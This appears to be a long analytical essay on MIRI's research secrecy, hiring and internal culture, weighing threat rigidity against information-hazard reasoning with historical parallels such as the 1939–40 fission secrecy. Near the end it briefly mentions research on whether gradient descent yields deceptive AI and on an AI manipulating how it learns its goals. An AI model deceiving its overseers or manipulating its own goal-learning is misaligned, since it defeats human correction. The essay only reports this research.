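Soares pointed to the long delay before an insight's consequences appear and to the many deep scientific discoveries that have had unexpected practical uses. Both points are fair, but they also apply to research outside alignment. If the consequences of an idea are that hard to foresee, any new mathematics might speed up AI, and nobody proposes that mathematicians stop publishing. These points justify keeping alignment research private only if alignment ideas are more likely than most to be dangerous. Soares believed they were, because he considered alignment and capabilities research closely related.

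Judging some fields riskier than others assumes that people can predict some of the risks. They can ask whether an idea would fit into methods already in use, or whether it makes training cheaper. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of how malicious or irresponsible people might use its results. This would take little effort and would catch some problems, though mostly those of finished techniques. MIRI was more worried about what unfinished ideas might eventually lead to, which a short assessment would probably miss.

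### The unilateralist's curse

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because a withheld result can still be published later, while publication can't be undone. However, when several people hold the same secret, any one of them can make it public even if the others want to keep it private.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyzed this situation. Suppose that several people can each take some action, such as publishing a discovery, and that all of them want only what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of acting, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The group's decision then depends on its most optimistic member. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be beneficial, and the errors of the *N* people are independent, the probability that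 at least one of them releases it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1, and people's estimates of it have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone mistakenly acts about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the probability that at least one acts is about 50 percent, and with ten it is about 82 percent, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

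Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies such as discussing the decision, voting on it, following existing institutions and setting a higher bar for acting alone. Under their assumptions, four people who cannot communicate should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 1. In the example above, this threshold cuts the probability of a harmful release from 50 percent to about 9 percent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who understand their situation can allow for the curse, so not everyone who acts alone is subject to it.

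The model supports a rule like MIRI's in one respect. Requiring an explicit decision to publish stops the most confident researcher from deciding for the whole institute. But the model gives MIRI less reason to withhold results from the world, because the curse arises only when several parties independently hold the same information, and nobody outside can release a result that only MIRI has.

The curse also works in reverse, though people cite this less often. When everyone must agree before anything happens, the most pessimistic person decides. At MIRI's closed retreats, for example, participants were to share nothing outside the retreat without everyone's active support. Suppose a result is worth releasing, with a true value of +1, and four people with the same errors as before must all approve it. They will block it about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem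 with the sign reversed, so their principle counts against lone vetoes as much as lone releases.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly favor their principle, because mavericks who defied their peers seem to have produced much progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries were so deferential that they may have benefited from a push to act alone. Neither side has counted cases, and a count would be difficult because people who decided to stay silent left few records.

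### What does withholding cost?

The case for waiting is that a researcher who delays can still publish later, after learning more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that publishing a result today would do 1 unit of good for safety, but that with probability *p* it would also speed up capabilities research and do 20 units of harm. Publishing today is then worth 1 − 20*p* on average. Suppose instead that MIRI waits five years, finds out for certain whether the result is dangerous, and publishes it only if it is safe. By then the result does half as much good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*) on average.

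Waiting is better if *p* is above about 2.6 percent. Because that threshold is low, someone could favor secrecy while thinking that most alignment results are harmless. But nobody has measured *p*, and if it were 1 percent, the same reasoning would favor publishing immediately.

Assuming that waiting will reveal how dangerous an idea is makes the case for secrecy look stronger than it is. People learn what an idea can do largely by working on it, and secrecy limits how many people can do that. After five years, MIRI might know little more than when it started and would have the same reasons to wait another five years.

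Delaying publication has drawbacks even when nobody else could have used the results immediately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) emphasizes that safety researchers need to show that a system will not do something even when people try to make it, which is much harder than showing what it can do. Such claims become credible by surviving determined attempts to refute them. An institute can organize these attempts internally, but its staff are likely to overlook the same things as one another.

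Bostrom also cautioned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so come to see publication as a danger. Since scholars tend to favor their own fields, Bostrom suggested bringing in less partial outsiders to help decide which knowledge to promote, as one response to information hazards. MIRI had no obvious commercial interest in secrecy, but it did have an interest in avoiding criticism.

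### Greater urgency should mean less secrecy

An organization concerned only about information hazards should become more open as it comes to think that AGI is closer. Soares himself accepted that a leaked insight would matter less if AGI was near. The numbers above also favor openness in that case. If AGI will arrive within five years, a result released after five years does no good, so publishing today is better whenever *p* is below 5 percent. Threat rigidity predicts the opposite response, because fear of AGI arriving soon should make an organization more closed.

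Explaining results takes time, which gave MIRI another reason for privacy, and one that becomes stronger with urgency. To separate the explanations, we would have to look at releases that take the staff almost no time, such as sending a finished draft to a trusted outsider, since being in a hurry is no reason to refuse these. If MIRI refused more of them as it came to expect AGI sooner, that would be evidence for threat rigidity. If it refused fewer, that would be evidence for concern about hazards. There appears to be no public record of such requests.

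The events of 2018 do not settle the matter because the information-hazard explanation makes no clear prediction for that year. MIRI's staff were alarmed by fast progress but disagreed about how near AGI was.

Soares's reasoning also applies to MIRI better than to most other organizations, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to the methods companies were using. A laboratory studying today's neural networks might discover something engineers could use next month, in which case a leak would be more dangerous the closer AGI was.

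Advances in deep learning since 2018 have weakened the information-hazard case for withholding MIRI's 2017 program, because they make it less likely that AGI will depend on a new foundation. Concern about hazards therefore explains MIRI's continued silence about that work less well than it explained the original decision, although the effort of writing up a failed project could easily account for the silence.

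### The physicists who withheld fission results

In 1939 and 1940, physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the episode from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had proposed in 1935 that researchers in a few countries share dangerous nuclear results only with one another. When news of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached him in New York in January 1939, he tried to put his proposal into practice. The urgent question was whether each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms and sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University thought a chain reaction unlikely, and he responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" But in March he agreed to delay a paper because his colleagues wanted to.

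By early April, Szilard and his friends had support from leading physicists in the United States and Britain. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted it could work. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes this to a single letter in an American journal. Weart found several motives. Joliot believed in open science and feared that rivals would publish first, which might cost his team the money for its nuclear power research. An inaccurate press report had also led the team to think the main facts were already public.

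On April 22, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programs followed. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one group decided for everyone. But the team also had its own interests at stake, which the model doesn't include.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Columbia withheld a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a promising material for slowing neutrons inside a reactor. That summer, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission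 to a committee of physicists. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers later with their original dates so that their authors would get credit.

Weart thought that withholding the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly rejected carbon and never obtained enough of the alternative, deuterium. Later research has weakened this claim. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), a group led by Patrick Park of Princeton University concluded that German graphite contained too much boron to serve as a moderator, so rejecting it was sensible. According to *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary from EPJ H, which published the research, equally discouraging tests put off both Fermi and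 his German counterpart in January 1941, and the Americans succeeded only after finding an unusually pure raw material later that year. The Columbia measurement might have encouraged German scientists to look for purer graphite, but it would not have supplied any, so Turner's paper is now a better candidate for a secret worth keeping.

The silence may also have alerted other countries to the bomb project. According to a biographical article in Scientific Russia, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that nuclear research had disappeared from foreign journals, inferred that the West was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too. Bostrom described how people who discover that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. The influence of Flerov's letter is uncertain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*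 says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and the Soviet government also had intelligence about the Western project.

The case gives some support to MIRI's claim that people cannot tell which results are dangerous. Turner did not realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not connected it with fission. But Breit's committee could sort many papers by danger because physicists knew what a reactor would require. Alignment researchers have no comparable knowledge of what AGI requires, so they would find sorting harder.

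Two features of the episode also fit threat rigidity. Control passed to a small committee, and alarm came before secrecy. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now essentially "on a war basis." However, the physicists gave up their most familiar routine, open publication, and they distinguished dangerous papers from harmless ones. People can therefore become secretive soon after becoming afraid and still have good reasons for secrecy.

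Fear led at least one physicist to share a dangerous idea he had meant to keep secret. Bostrom and colleagues recount that Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that fission could produce an enormous explosion and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start the British bomb project.

### Did MIRI's secrecy track danger?

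Breit's committee required every paper on fission to be submitted for review, then cleared the harmless ones for publication. Soares described no routine review of this kind at MIRI. MIRI's default of nondisclosure also covered work that he expected most outsiders to consider of academic interest but no practical use. For example, he did not expect its new methods to recognize cats in photographs anytime soon.

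As the analogy with probability theory shows, an idea can be useless to engineers today and still lead to something powerful in twenty years. The same research can therefore be both too impractical to be worth sharing and too dangerous to release. But the longer an idea takes to become useful, the more likely AGI is to arrive first by another route.

A better defense is that a blanket rule spares researchers from judging each idea as it occurs to them. If the rule had covered only dangerous ideas, Soares's colleagues would have kept flinching. This defense justifies keeping everything private at first, but not keeping a result private after someone has judged it harmless, unless preparing it for release would take too much time.

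For MIRI, the earlier calculation should therefore put the chance that people worried about hazards would withhold harmless results nearer 0.5 than 0.2, so withholding them is little evidence of threat rigidity.

At the level of whole programs, MIRI's secrecy roughly matched the danger of the research. MIRI went on publishing parts of Agent Foundations but kept the 2017 program private, including its search for an alternative to gradient descent. Someone worried about capabilities would have made about the same choice. But the 2017 program was also the newest work and the least ready to explain, so an institute that simply disliked showing unfinished ideas would have kept it private too.

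## Did hiring and internal secrecy cut MIRI off from criticism?

When outsiders see less of an institute's research, its own staff have to find most of the mistakes. So how much MIRI lost through its 2018 policy depends on whom it hired and how freely they could question one another.

### How MIRI found its researchers

Most ways of joining MIRI in 2018 began with meeting someone who worked there. Programmers could attend a four-and-a-half-day workshop on AI risk that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). People could apply for a place or nominate a friend, but Nate Soares said the workshops were open only to those whom Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, "arbitrarily deems" likely to meet the institute's technical standard for hiring. The summer fellowships and internships suited mathematicians better. Someone who knew a member of staff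 could get in touch with them, and anyone could apply for a job directly. Recruits had to live in Berkeley to work on the projects that MIRI found most exciting.

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire "around ten" researchers over the next two years. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20. The team must therefore have had about eleven members when the plan began. MIRI held eight workshops in 2019 and expected to hold ten in 2020. It considered them the best way it knew to find researchers, and some attendees later joined other AI safety organizations.

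MIRI was also relaxing some of its hiring requirements. Soares wrote that it had once required an extremely close fit with its "research taste", meaning a person's sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. A fairly close fit was now enough, because the new software-heavy research could use good engineers from many backgrounds, while the older work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or previous research. MIRI also offered to fund, or help find funding for, people with good new alignment ideas outside its own agenda.

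The three newest recruits named in the 2019 appeal were a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, a student finishing a mathematics degree at Oberlin College, and an independent researcher on existential risk. Not requiring a doctorate has an ambiguous effect on criticism. It admits people whom a university department would overlook, but it may also leave MIRI's staff with fewer colleagues who have spent years defending their work to academics with different assumptions.

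Around 2018, MIRI doubled its research team and widened the range of skills it would accept. If fear had made it rigid, its hiring should have become more cautious and more uniform. But MIRI did much less to relax its demand that recruits share its view of the problem. Soares still wanted people who took seriously the task of becoming less confused about alignment and who wanted to do so quickly.

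### Becoming alike without a threat

An organization can fill up with similar people even if nobody in it is afraid. The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider explained this in *The People Make the Place* (1987) with his attraction-selection-attrition model. People apply to organizations whose aims and members appeal to them, the organizations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Schneider gave founders a large role, because their goals shape what the organization does and so whom it attracts. He warned that a very uniform organization may fail to adapt when its surroundings change.

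The model predicts some of the same behavior as threat rigidity, including agreement with the founder and little interest in rival ideas, but it does not require a threat. It describes a slow process that begins when an organization is founded, whereas threat rigidity should appear after a threat does.

MIRI seems to have strongly attracted people who shared its outlook. Soares acknowledged that many people find this outlook strange or silly at first, and that some come round after months or years of exposure. He suggested that potential recruits read Yudkowsky's books, attend CFAR workshops or spend time with people in or near MIRI. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) described choosing MIRI over a machine learning job at Google, partly because her colleagues would be people who organized their lives around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays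 on reasoning. She had already reached many of the ideas in the essays independently.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three steps combine. Suppose 2,000 people are skilled enough to work at an institute, and half of them share its outlook.

| Stage | Share the outlook | Do not share it | Proportion who share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Apply (10% and 2%) | 100 | 20 | 83% |
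| Receive and accept an offer (20% and 10%) | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Still there after three years (80% and 50%) | 16 | 1 | 94% |

Now suppose that the institute stops favoring applicants who share its outlook and hires 20 percent of both groups. It hires 20 people who share its outlook and four who do not, and after three years 16 and two remain. The proportion who share the outlook falls only from 94 to 89 percent, because most of the sorting happened before anyone applied. MIRI's more relaxed attitude toward research taste changed only the hiring step. Workshops aimed at strangers could have done more, since they affected who thought of applying, but asking people to nominate their friends probably reaches many who already agree.

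Secrecy probably strengthened the first step. It made recruitment harder, as Soares expected, and may also have changed which researchers came forward. Someone who can't read an institute's current research has to decide whether to join based on its general arguments and its people, which is easier for those who already trust the people. This effect would have occurred even if MIRI didn't intend it, and whether the reason for secrecy was fear, information hazards or a wish to save time.

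People at MIRI shared an outlook but did not always agree about research. MIRI reported a fairly flat management structure in which researchers followed their own judgment in mathematical work and weren't expected to agree with each other. Abram Demski changed his mind in late 2018 about the decision theory behind much of MIRI's older work, and he published his reasons. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, worked on amplification, an approach developed mainly at OpenAI. In November 2019, Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* and said he would give his own views without clearing his answers with anyone else at MIRI. Few organizations that had centralized control out of fear would let a recruiter do this.

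MIRI's later hires also came from the field around it. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalled a team that began with three people in September 2022, added two around January from MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers, and added another soon afterward. Soares mentored the team loosely, talking with its members for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. By then other organizations were training and selecting many of the people MIRI might hire, so some of the uniformity in its staff would have come from the field as a whole. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) describes a similar pressure, the widespread feeling that researchers must join a company to study the best models.

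### What Taylor said about secrecy inside MIRI

The most detailed criticism of MIRI's internal secrecy comes from Taylor, who worked there as a researcher from 2015 until June 2017. She left nearly a year and a half before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, so she was describing earlier and perhaps more improvised rules.

Taylor connected the secrecy directly with alarm about how soon human-level AI would arrive. At a conference on beneficial AI in early 2017, she heard another attendee joke about a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently convincing people that human-level AI was only five to 15 years away. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner, and according to Taylor this change sped up everything else. MIRI became very secretive, and many of her colleagues began working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing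 about.

This is the most direct testimony that fear for humanity came before secrecy at MIRI, as one version of the threat rigidity hypothesis predicts. It also puts the start of the secrecy earlier, in 2017. But worry about the possible hazards of the program that began that year could have led to secrecy even if expectations about timing had not changed. One reader who disagreed with much of what Taylor wrote shared her sense that something substantial had changed at MIRI around 2017, though that doesn't show what caused the change.

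Readers were most troubled by Taylor's recollection that researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that they had one. Instead, they were to discuss their projects with an executive, who would put people doing similar work in touch. Taylor's second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), identifies the executive as Soares.

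If Taylor remembered the rule correctly, researchers communicated less, and what they did communicate passed through one senior person. Staw and colleagues predicted both effects. The rule is much better evidence of restriction of information than the 2018 policy, which concerned what MIRI told outsiders.

The rule also conflicts with one of MIRI's later arguments for secrecy, which was that secrecy let colleagues discuss ideas before deciding whether to release them. Colleagues get little of that benefit if they aren't allowed to ask about one another's work. Taylor complained about the rule when she heard it and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result. If it did, the 2018 policy may have been partly an improvement, since it would have made sharing ideas outside the institute harder but sharing them within it easier.

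Taylor also described pressure not to publish. Someone discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when people would develop advanced AI, arguing that open discussion among people in her circle would make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. MIRI also kept private some mathematics about extortion and about agents that commit in advance to a course of action, and Taylor said the harm this secrecy was supposed to prevent went mostly unspecified. In her experience, colleagues constantly urged her to consider the damage that publishing might do, but not the damage from secrecy.

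Some of Taylor's claims concern loyalty to Yudkowsky. Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, had become a critic of the institute and its leaders. Taylor reported that Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, objected that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head." Taylor took the worry to be that people would stop agreeing on who their leader was and would lose motivation. Salamon later explained that she had been concerned about bias, since the criticism only ever lowered people's opinions. If Taylor's interpretation is right, the episode resembles what threat rigidity theory predicts, which is that a group facing an outside danger will support its existing leaders. On Salamon's account, she was objecting to unbalanced criticism, as people do in all kinds of organizations.

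On another occasion, someone in the surrounding community told Taylor that if she doubted AGI was near, she must think she was a better judge of how to reason than Yudkowsky. Taylor noted that Yudkowsky himself would reject this way of arguing. The remark shows that one person deferred to the founder more than he would have wanted, but it is weak evidence about MIRI's policy.

Taylor's broadest objection does not depend on who said what. MIRI asked its staff and donors to believe extraordinary claims about its importance. Taylor argued that it withheld the information they needed to judge those claims, on the grounds that the information was dangerous, and also withheld what they needed to judge whether it really was dangerous. People inside or outside the institute could then accept or reject the leaders' judgment, but not check it. Any secrecy about hazards creates this problem, even when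 it is justified, so it matters whether someone independent can look at the work. An outside reviewer arranged by a funder could do some of this checking, but only if MIRI showed the reviewer the research it considered dangerous.

### What Soares disputed

Soares asked Taylor whether she objected to a critical reply, and when she did not, he answered her publicly on LessWrong. He addressed only the passages that cited him personally. He thought many of her claims began from something true but had become oddly distorted.

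Soares's account of the rule about colleagues differs from hers mainly in how the rule arose. He recalled that several researchers wanted to do closed research, and that long discussions followed about how much each project could keep private. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private. They found it harder to decide whether a project could hide who was on it, and whether people on one project would undermine a more secretive one by naming their own collaborators. Soares said he wanted everyone to stop debating these questions and return to research, so he told them, more or less, to come to him if they were having trouble.

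On this account, the researchers asked for the secrecy and project leaders controlled it, while Soares offered help with the problems it caused. That would be evidence against constriction of control. Taylor replied that the idea may well have come from other researchers, but that she remembered hearing of it at a meeting as an instruction from above. She accepted that not everyone remembered such a policy, but said that Yudkowsky, in a recent conversation, had not disputed that it existed at some point. The two accounts could both be accurate, because a director's suggestion can easily sound like an order to someone who works for him.

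They also disagreed about how MIRI's leaders treated people with other views:

- Contact with critics. Taylor wrote that Soares was unhappy about Vassar talking to MIRI's researchers. Soares remembered a different visitor, who was spending a lot of time in the office with one researcher. He asked the researcher whether they wanted these conversations or just found it hard to leave politely, and when the researcher said they wanted them, he left the matter alone. Taylor had heard her version secondhand, and she corrected her essay.
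- Accusations of bad faith. Soares had published a post discouraging people from accusing others of acting in bad faith, which Taylor included among the pressures against criticism. Soares replied that he thought such accusations were usually mistaken and damaged trust that everyone relied on. He did not mean that people should hide what they believed.
- Persuading other laboratories. Taylor had suggested convincing researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to care about alignment, and recalled MIRI's leaders calling this naive. Soares said that persuasion might take too long, and that he expected leading laboratories to be much more receptive to an actual solution.
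- A claim about AGI. Taylor understood Soares to be saying that the ideas needed to build AGI were probably already public and that she could work out how to combine them. Soares said he had been arguing that nobody could rule this out, and that he had never considered it likely.

Taylor added his corrections to her essays but defended some of her original interpretations as reasonable at the time. One critic wrote that he would now assume any summary she gave of another person's words was more likely wrong than right. That seems too harsh for her account of the rule on colleagues, since Soares's own account confirms that researchers debated whether they could reveal who was working with whom. Her reports of what people meant deserve more caution than her reports of the rules.

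The last disagreement shows how secrecy can cause misunderstandings of this kind. Taylor had studied machine learning at Stanford and found it absurd that she might be able to design an AGI alone. In a more open institute, she could have asked several colleagues whether the necessary ideas existed and learned within a day how seriously to take the remark.

### The comparison with military secrecy

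One commenter thought readers were too shocked by secrecy between coworkers. People who work for military contractors and some government agencies follow similar rules. Even with the required security clearance, they may discuss classified work only with colleagues who need to know. They can't admit that certain projects exist, and if they are unsure whether something is classified, they ask someone more senior. The commenter did not know how MIRI had applied its rule and took no position on whether its research needed protection, but thought that if it did, the arrangements Taylor described seemed fairly reasonable.

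Taylor agreed that coworkers might have good reasons to keep some secrets from one another, but she objected that the ban on asking protected almost nothing. A researcher could have said "I'm on a secret project" without describing the project, so the ban concealed only which people had secrets. Nobody could work out how to build AI from that, and anyone trying would learn more from published papers. Because a less restrictive rule would have protected the research just as well, Taylor inferred that the ban had another motive, perhaps to control people by isolating them from one another. She also denied that a practice must be sensible just because established institutions follow it.

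The first half of her argument is stronger than the second. Forbidding the question can be reasonable, because if everyone without a secret answers freely, a refusal identifies those who have one. This matters to an intelligence agency, whose enemies may want to know whom to approach, but it mattered much less among about eleven researchers who saw one another every day. Still, a poorly designed rule does not show that anyone wished to dominate others. Another commenter offered a more ordinary explanation, that many researchers found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule she remembered was compulsory. That only partly answers the suggestion, because leaders can impose a simple rule for the same reason.

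The rule's lack of selectivity fits threat rigidity fairly well, since it concealed something that could not plausibly cause harm. But haste would also have produced such a rule. Soares describes a busy director trying to end a tedious argument, and people in that position often choose rules that are stricter than necessary.

Internal secrecy would have badly harmed such a small institute. If the members of a team of eleven can't ask one another about their work, a single executive has to notice when someone in any of the 55 possible pairs has already solved the other's problem or could see a flaw in the other's work. A large contractor that separates its projects may still have dozens of people on each one, but a secret project at MIRI might have had only two or three members, and nobody else could check their work.

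### Living and working together in 2020

In March 2020, MIRI responded to the pandemic by moving much of its work to more rural areas and relying more on remote work. Many researchers spent the year in small quarantine groups, living and working in the same place. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million that year, up from an earlier estimate of $6.8 million, mainly because of relocation and health precautions.

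MIRI (2020) reported that many of these researchers had found the benefits surprisingly large. Coordination felt faster, and people learned sooner whether an idea was working. They put more effort into experiments that could settle an important disagreement, and they changed direction more often as a result, most notably by turning away from the 2017 program. To some, daily life now felt like a good research retreat. For several years MIRI had been considering a move out of the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because of its housing shortage and aspects of its culture, and the experience made leaving more attractive.

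The virus was a real external danger, and the researchers responded by gathering in one place, but they then experimented with new ways of working and abandoned an old plan. If the report is accurate, a small group cut off from most other company became more flexible, which threat rigidity would not predict. People who live together can ask each other half-formed questions over breakfast, and they may find it easier to admit to friends than to a wider audience that something isn't working. This arrangement differs considerably from the rule Taylor described, though outsiders could see little of the research in either period.

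The report has obvious limits. MIRI described how the work felt but did not count experiments or decisions before and after the move. People who disliked the arrangement may have been less inclined to say so while they depended on their housemates for company. The move also coincided with several changes, including quieter surroundings, shorter distances between colleagues and the loss of the Berkeley office. And faster agreement is valuable only if the group agrees on the right thing, which is hard for its members to judge when they see few other people.

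### Outside correction against speed and trust

MIRI could find some kinds of errors in its work without outside critics. Soares told prospective engineers that they would often know whether they had succeeded, because they could run their code through a type-checker, a tool that finds certain inconsistencies in a program, or see whether they had proved a claim. A type-checker gives the same result whoever wrote the program, and a mathematician who shares all of MIRI's beliefs about AI can still find a gap in a proof. A small group whose members trust one another may catch such errors better than a large public one, because they can show each other unfinished work without embarrassment.

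No proof or type-checker can show that a theorem matters for alignment, or that a new foundation for AI could work. Those judgments depend on assumptions that MIRI's hiring tended to select for, so outside criticism was most valuable there and secrecy did the most harm. After the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, who had built his reputation outside AI safety, moved to Berkeley in 2019, MIRI credited him with giving its engineering projects some practical grounding. He could help without MIRI making its research public. Bringing in a few more people like him under promises of confidentiality would have restored some of the outside criticism that MIRI lost through secrecy, with little risk of a leak.

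MIRI was not entirely cut off from criticism. It hired strangers through its workshops, its researchers disagreed publicly with one another, and its former director answered a hostile essay in detail. But hiring and secrecy both weakened criticism from well-informed people who doubted the whole approach. Such people were unlikely to apply, and from outside they could not learn enough about the 2017 program to make specific objections. Hiring alone would have caused some of this even at an institute that did not fear catastrophe. Only the reported ban on colleagues' questions looks distinctively like threat rigidity, and the evidence for it is mainly one researcher's memory of a rule that may have lasted only a few months.

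The testimony on both sides is limited. The reports of faster work and good hiring come from posts MIRI wrote for its supporters, one of them to raise a million dollars. Taylor published her account more than four years after leaving, in essays that also made a wider argument about the community. She said that fear had kept her from writing sooner, and that it became easier after LessWrong readers responded fairly well to a former member's criticism of another group, Leverage Research. She also praised the research she had done at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google. Most commenters had never worked at MIRI. Kwa has publicly discussed his time there, but he joined more than five years after Taylor left. Without accounts from more of Taylor's colleagues, it is hard to tell whether those who kept quiet had been content, had promised not to speak, or shared her fear of the response.

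## Did MIRI change course when its plans failed?

Threat rigidity theory predicts that an organization in danger will return to its dominant response and keep repeating it, even after it has stopped working. Two episodes at MIRI are good tests of this prediction. Its leaders had lost faith in the 2017 program by the end of 2020, and in Agent Foundations, the mathematical research MIRI had pursued for about a decade, by 2024.

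### What MIRI tried in 2017

The 2017 program grew out of ideas from three people: Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015. In MIRI's 2018 announcement, Soares described three kinds of research:

- A new foundation for optimization. Optimization here means a computer's search for better solutions to a problem. MIRI wanted its alternative to gradient descent to handle just as wide a range of problems, though it did not have to be faster or cheaper.
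- Transparent pieces of thinking. Early AI researchers wrote knowledge into their programs as explicit symbols and rules. People could read these, but the programs coped badly with the real world. MIRI hoped to make parts of a system's reasoning easy to read without going back to that approach.
- Deeper experiments. MIRI wanted to study alignment problems in software that were more fundamental than any that researchers had previously tested that way.

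The researchers often analyzed their Haskell code using type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions into types and forbids combinations that don't fit. They wanted to reason clearly about the systems they built.

Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon," and some of his colleagues hoped that it would eventually open a way into every basic alignment problem on their list. He also admitted that outsiders would have trouble seeing the progress. MIRI judged its results by how much confusion they removed, and for the time being it had to support those judgments mostly with abstract arguments and only weakly with working demonstrations. Its researchers had no measure comparable to an image classifier's error rate from which they could see that they were failing.

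The program relied on software and repeated experiments, which was new for MIRI, but Soares presented it as another approach to the problem MIRI had always worked on. He warned applicants that if MIRI's earlier results on logic and decision theory did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. The newspapers Gilbert studied also invested in something new while keeping their old way of working. MIRI changed more than they did, since it altered its methods and the kind of people it hired, but it kept its standard for what counted as progress.

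### How much did MIRI stake on the program?

A MIRI staff member later wrote that the institute "went all-in" on this research program. In December 2020, MIRI called the program its largest focus of the past few years, but said it had been running many others in parallel.

Some of that other research had little in common with the 2017 program. Evan Hubinger devised two alternatives to AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other before a human judge. He also mentored two newcomers to the field, one of whom wrote about whether gradient descent would produce deceptive AI. Stuart Armstrong, a research associate, worked with three DeepMind researchers on how an AI system might manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. Abram Demski revised an argument that people who follow a well-known theory of rational choice can be led into bets they are sure to lose.

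"All-in" describes MIRI's leaders better than the institute as a whole. Soares and Yudkowsky put their main efforts into the 2017 program, and most of the growth in hiring was meant to support it, but researchers who preferred other problems could still work on them. MIRI does not appear to have published figures on how its staff divided their time, so it is uncertain how much of their work went to the program.

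### The verdict of December 2020

In December 2019, MIRI reported that the program was making steady progress but that its concrete results were disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, a better-run project might succeed. If the problem was too difficult, other researchers' prospects would look worse too. But if the theory was flawed, MIRI's leaders had a reason to be less confident in their judgment of which research was promising, including their low opinion of everyone else's work.

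MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen, and they expected their next attempt to differ from whatever was popular elsewhere in the field. This makes sense if their plans failed because the problem was too difficult or the execution was poor, but it is harder to justify if the theory was flawed, which Soares had not ruled out.

Still, MIRI stopped, and Soares explained that alignment researchers were working under a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning for one more likely to finish in time. Urgency led MIRI to give up a plan, whereas threat rigidity theory predicts that urgency would make the leaders hold on to it. Because hardly anyone outside MIRI could see the research, the leaders could also have avoided admitting failure by reporting steady progress for several more years, with little risk of being contradicted.

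MIRI did not stop everything at once. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and a few stayed on to try to rescue the research. Others moved to new experiments, and some left because the new direction didn't suit their skills. MIRI considered three ways forward, which it did not treat as exclusive: hosting varied approaches to alignment, committing to an entirely new approach if it found one, and applying what it had learned to later work.

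Secrecy may have contributed to the slow progress. After leaving in 2024, Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He had the impression that this slows research considerably, although some people at MIRI disagreed. Much of his own work was public, so he was not writing as a central member of the 2017 program. But if he was right, MIRI's leaders may have abandoned an idea partly because of the secrecy they had imposed on it. They would have had trouble noticing this, because they had no open version of the same research to compare it with.

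### Two years without a plan

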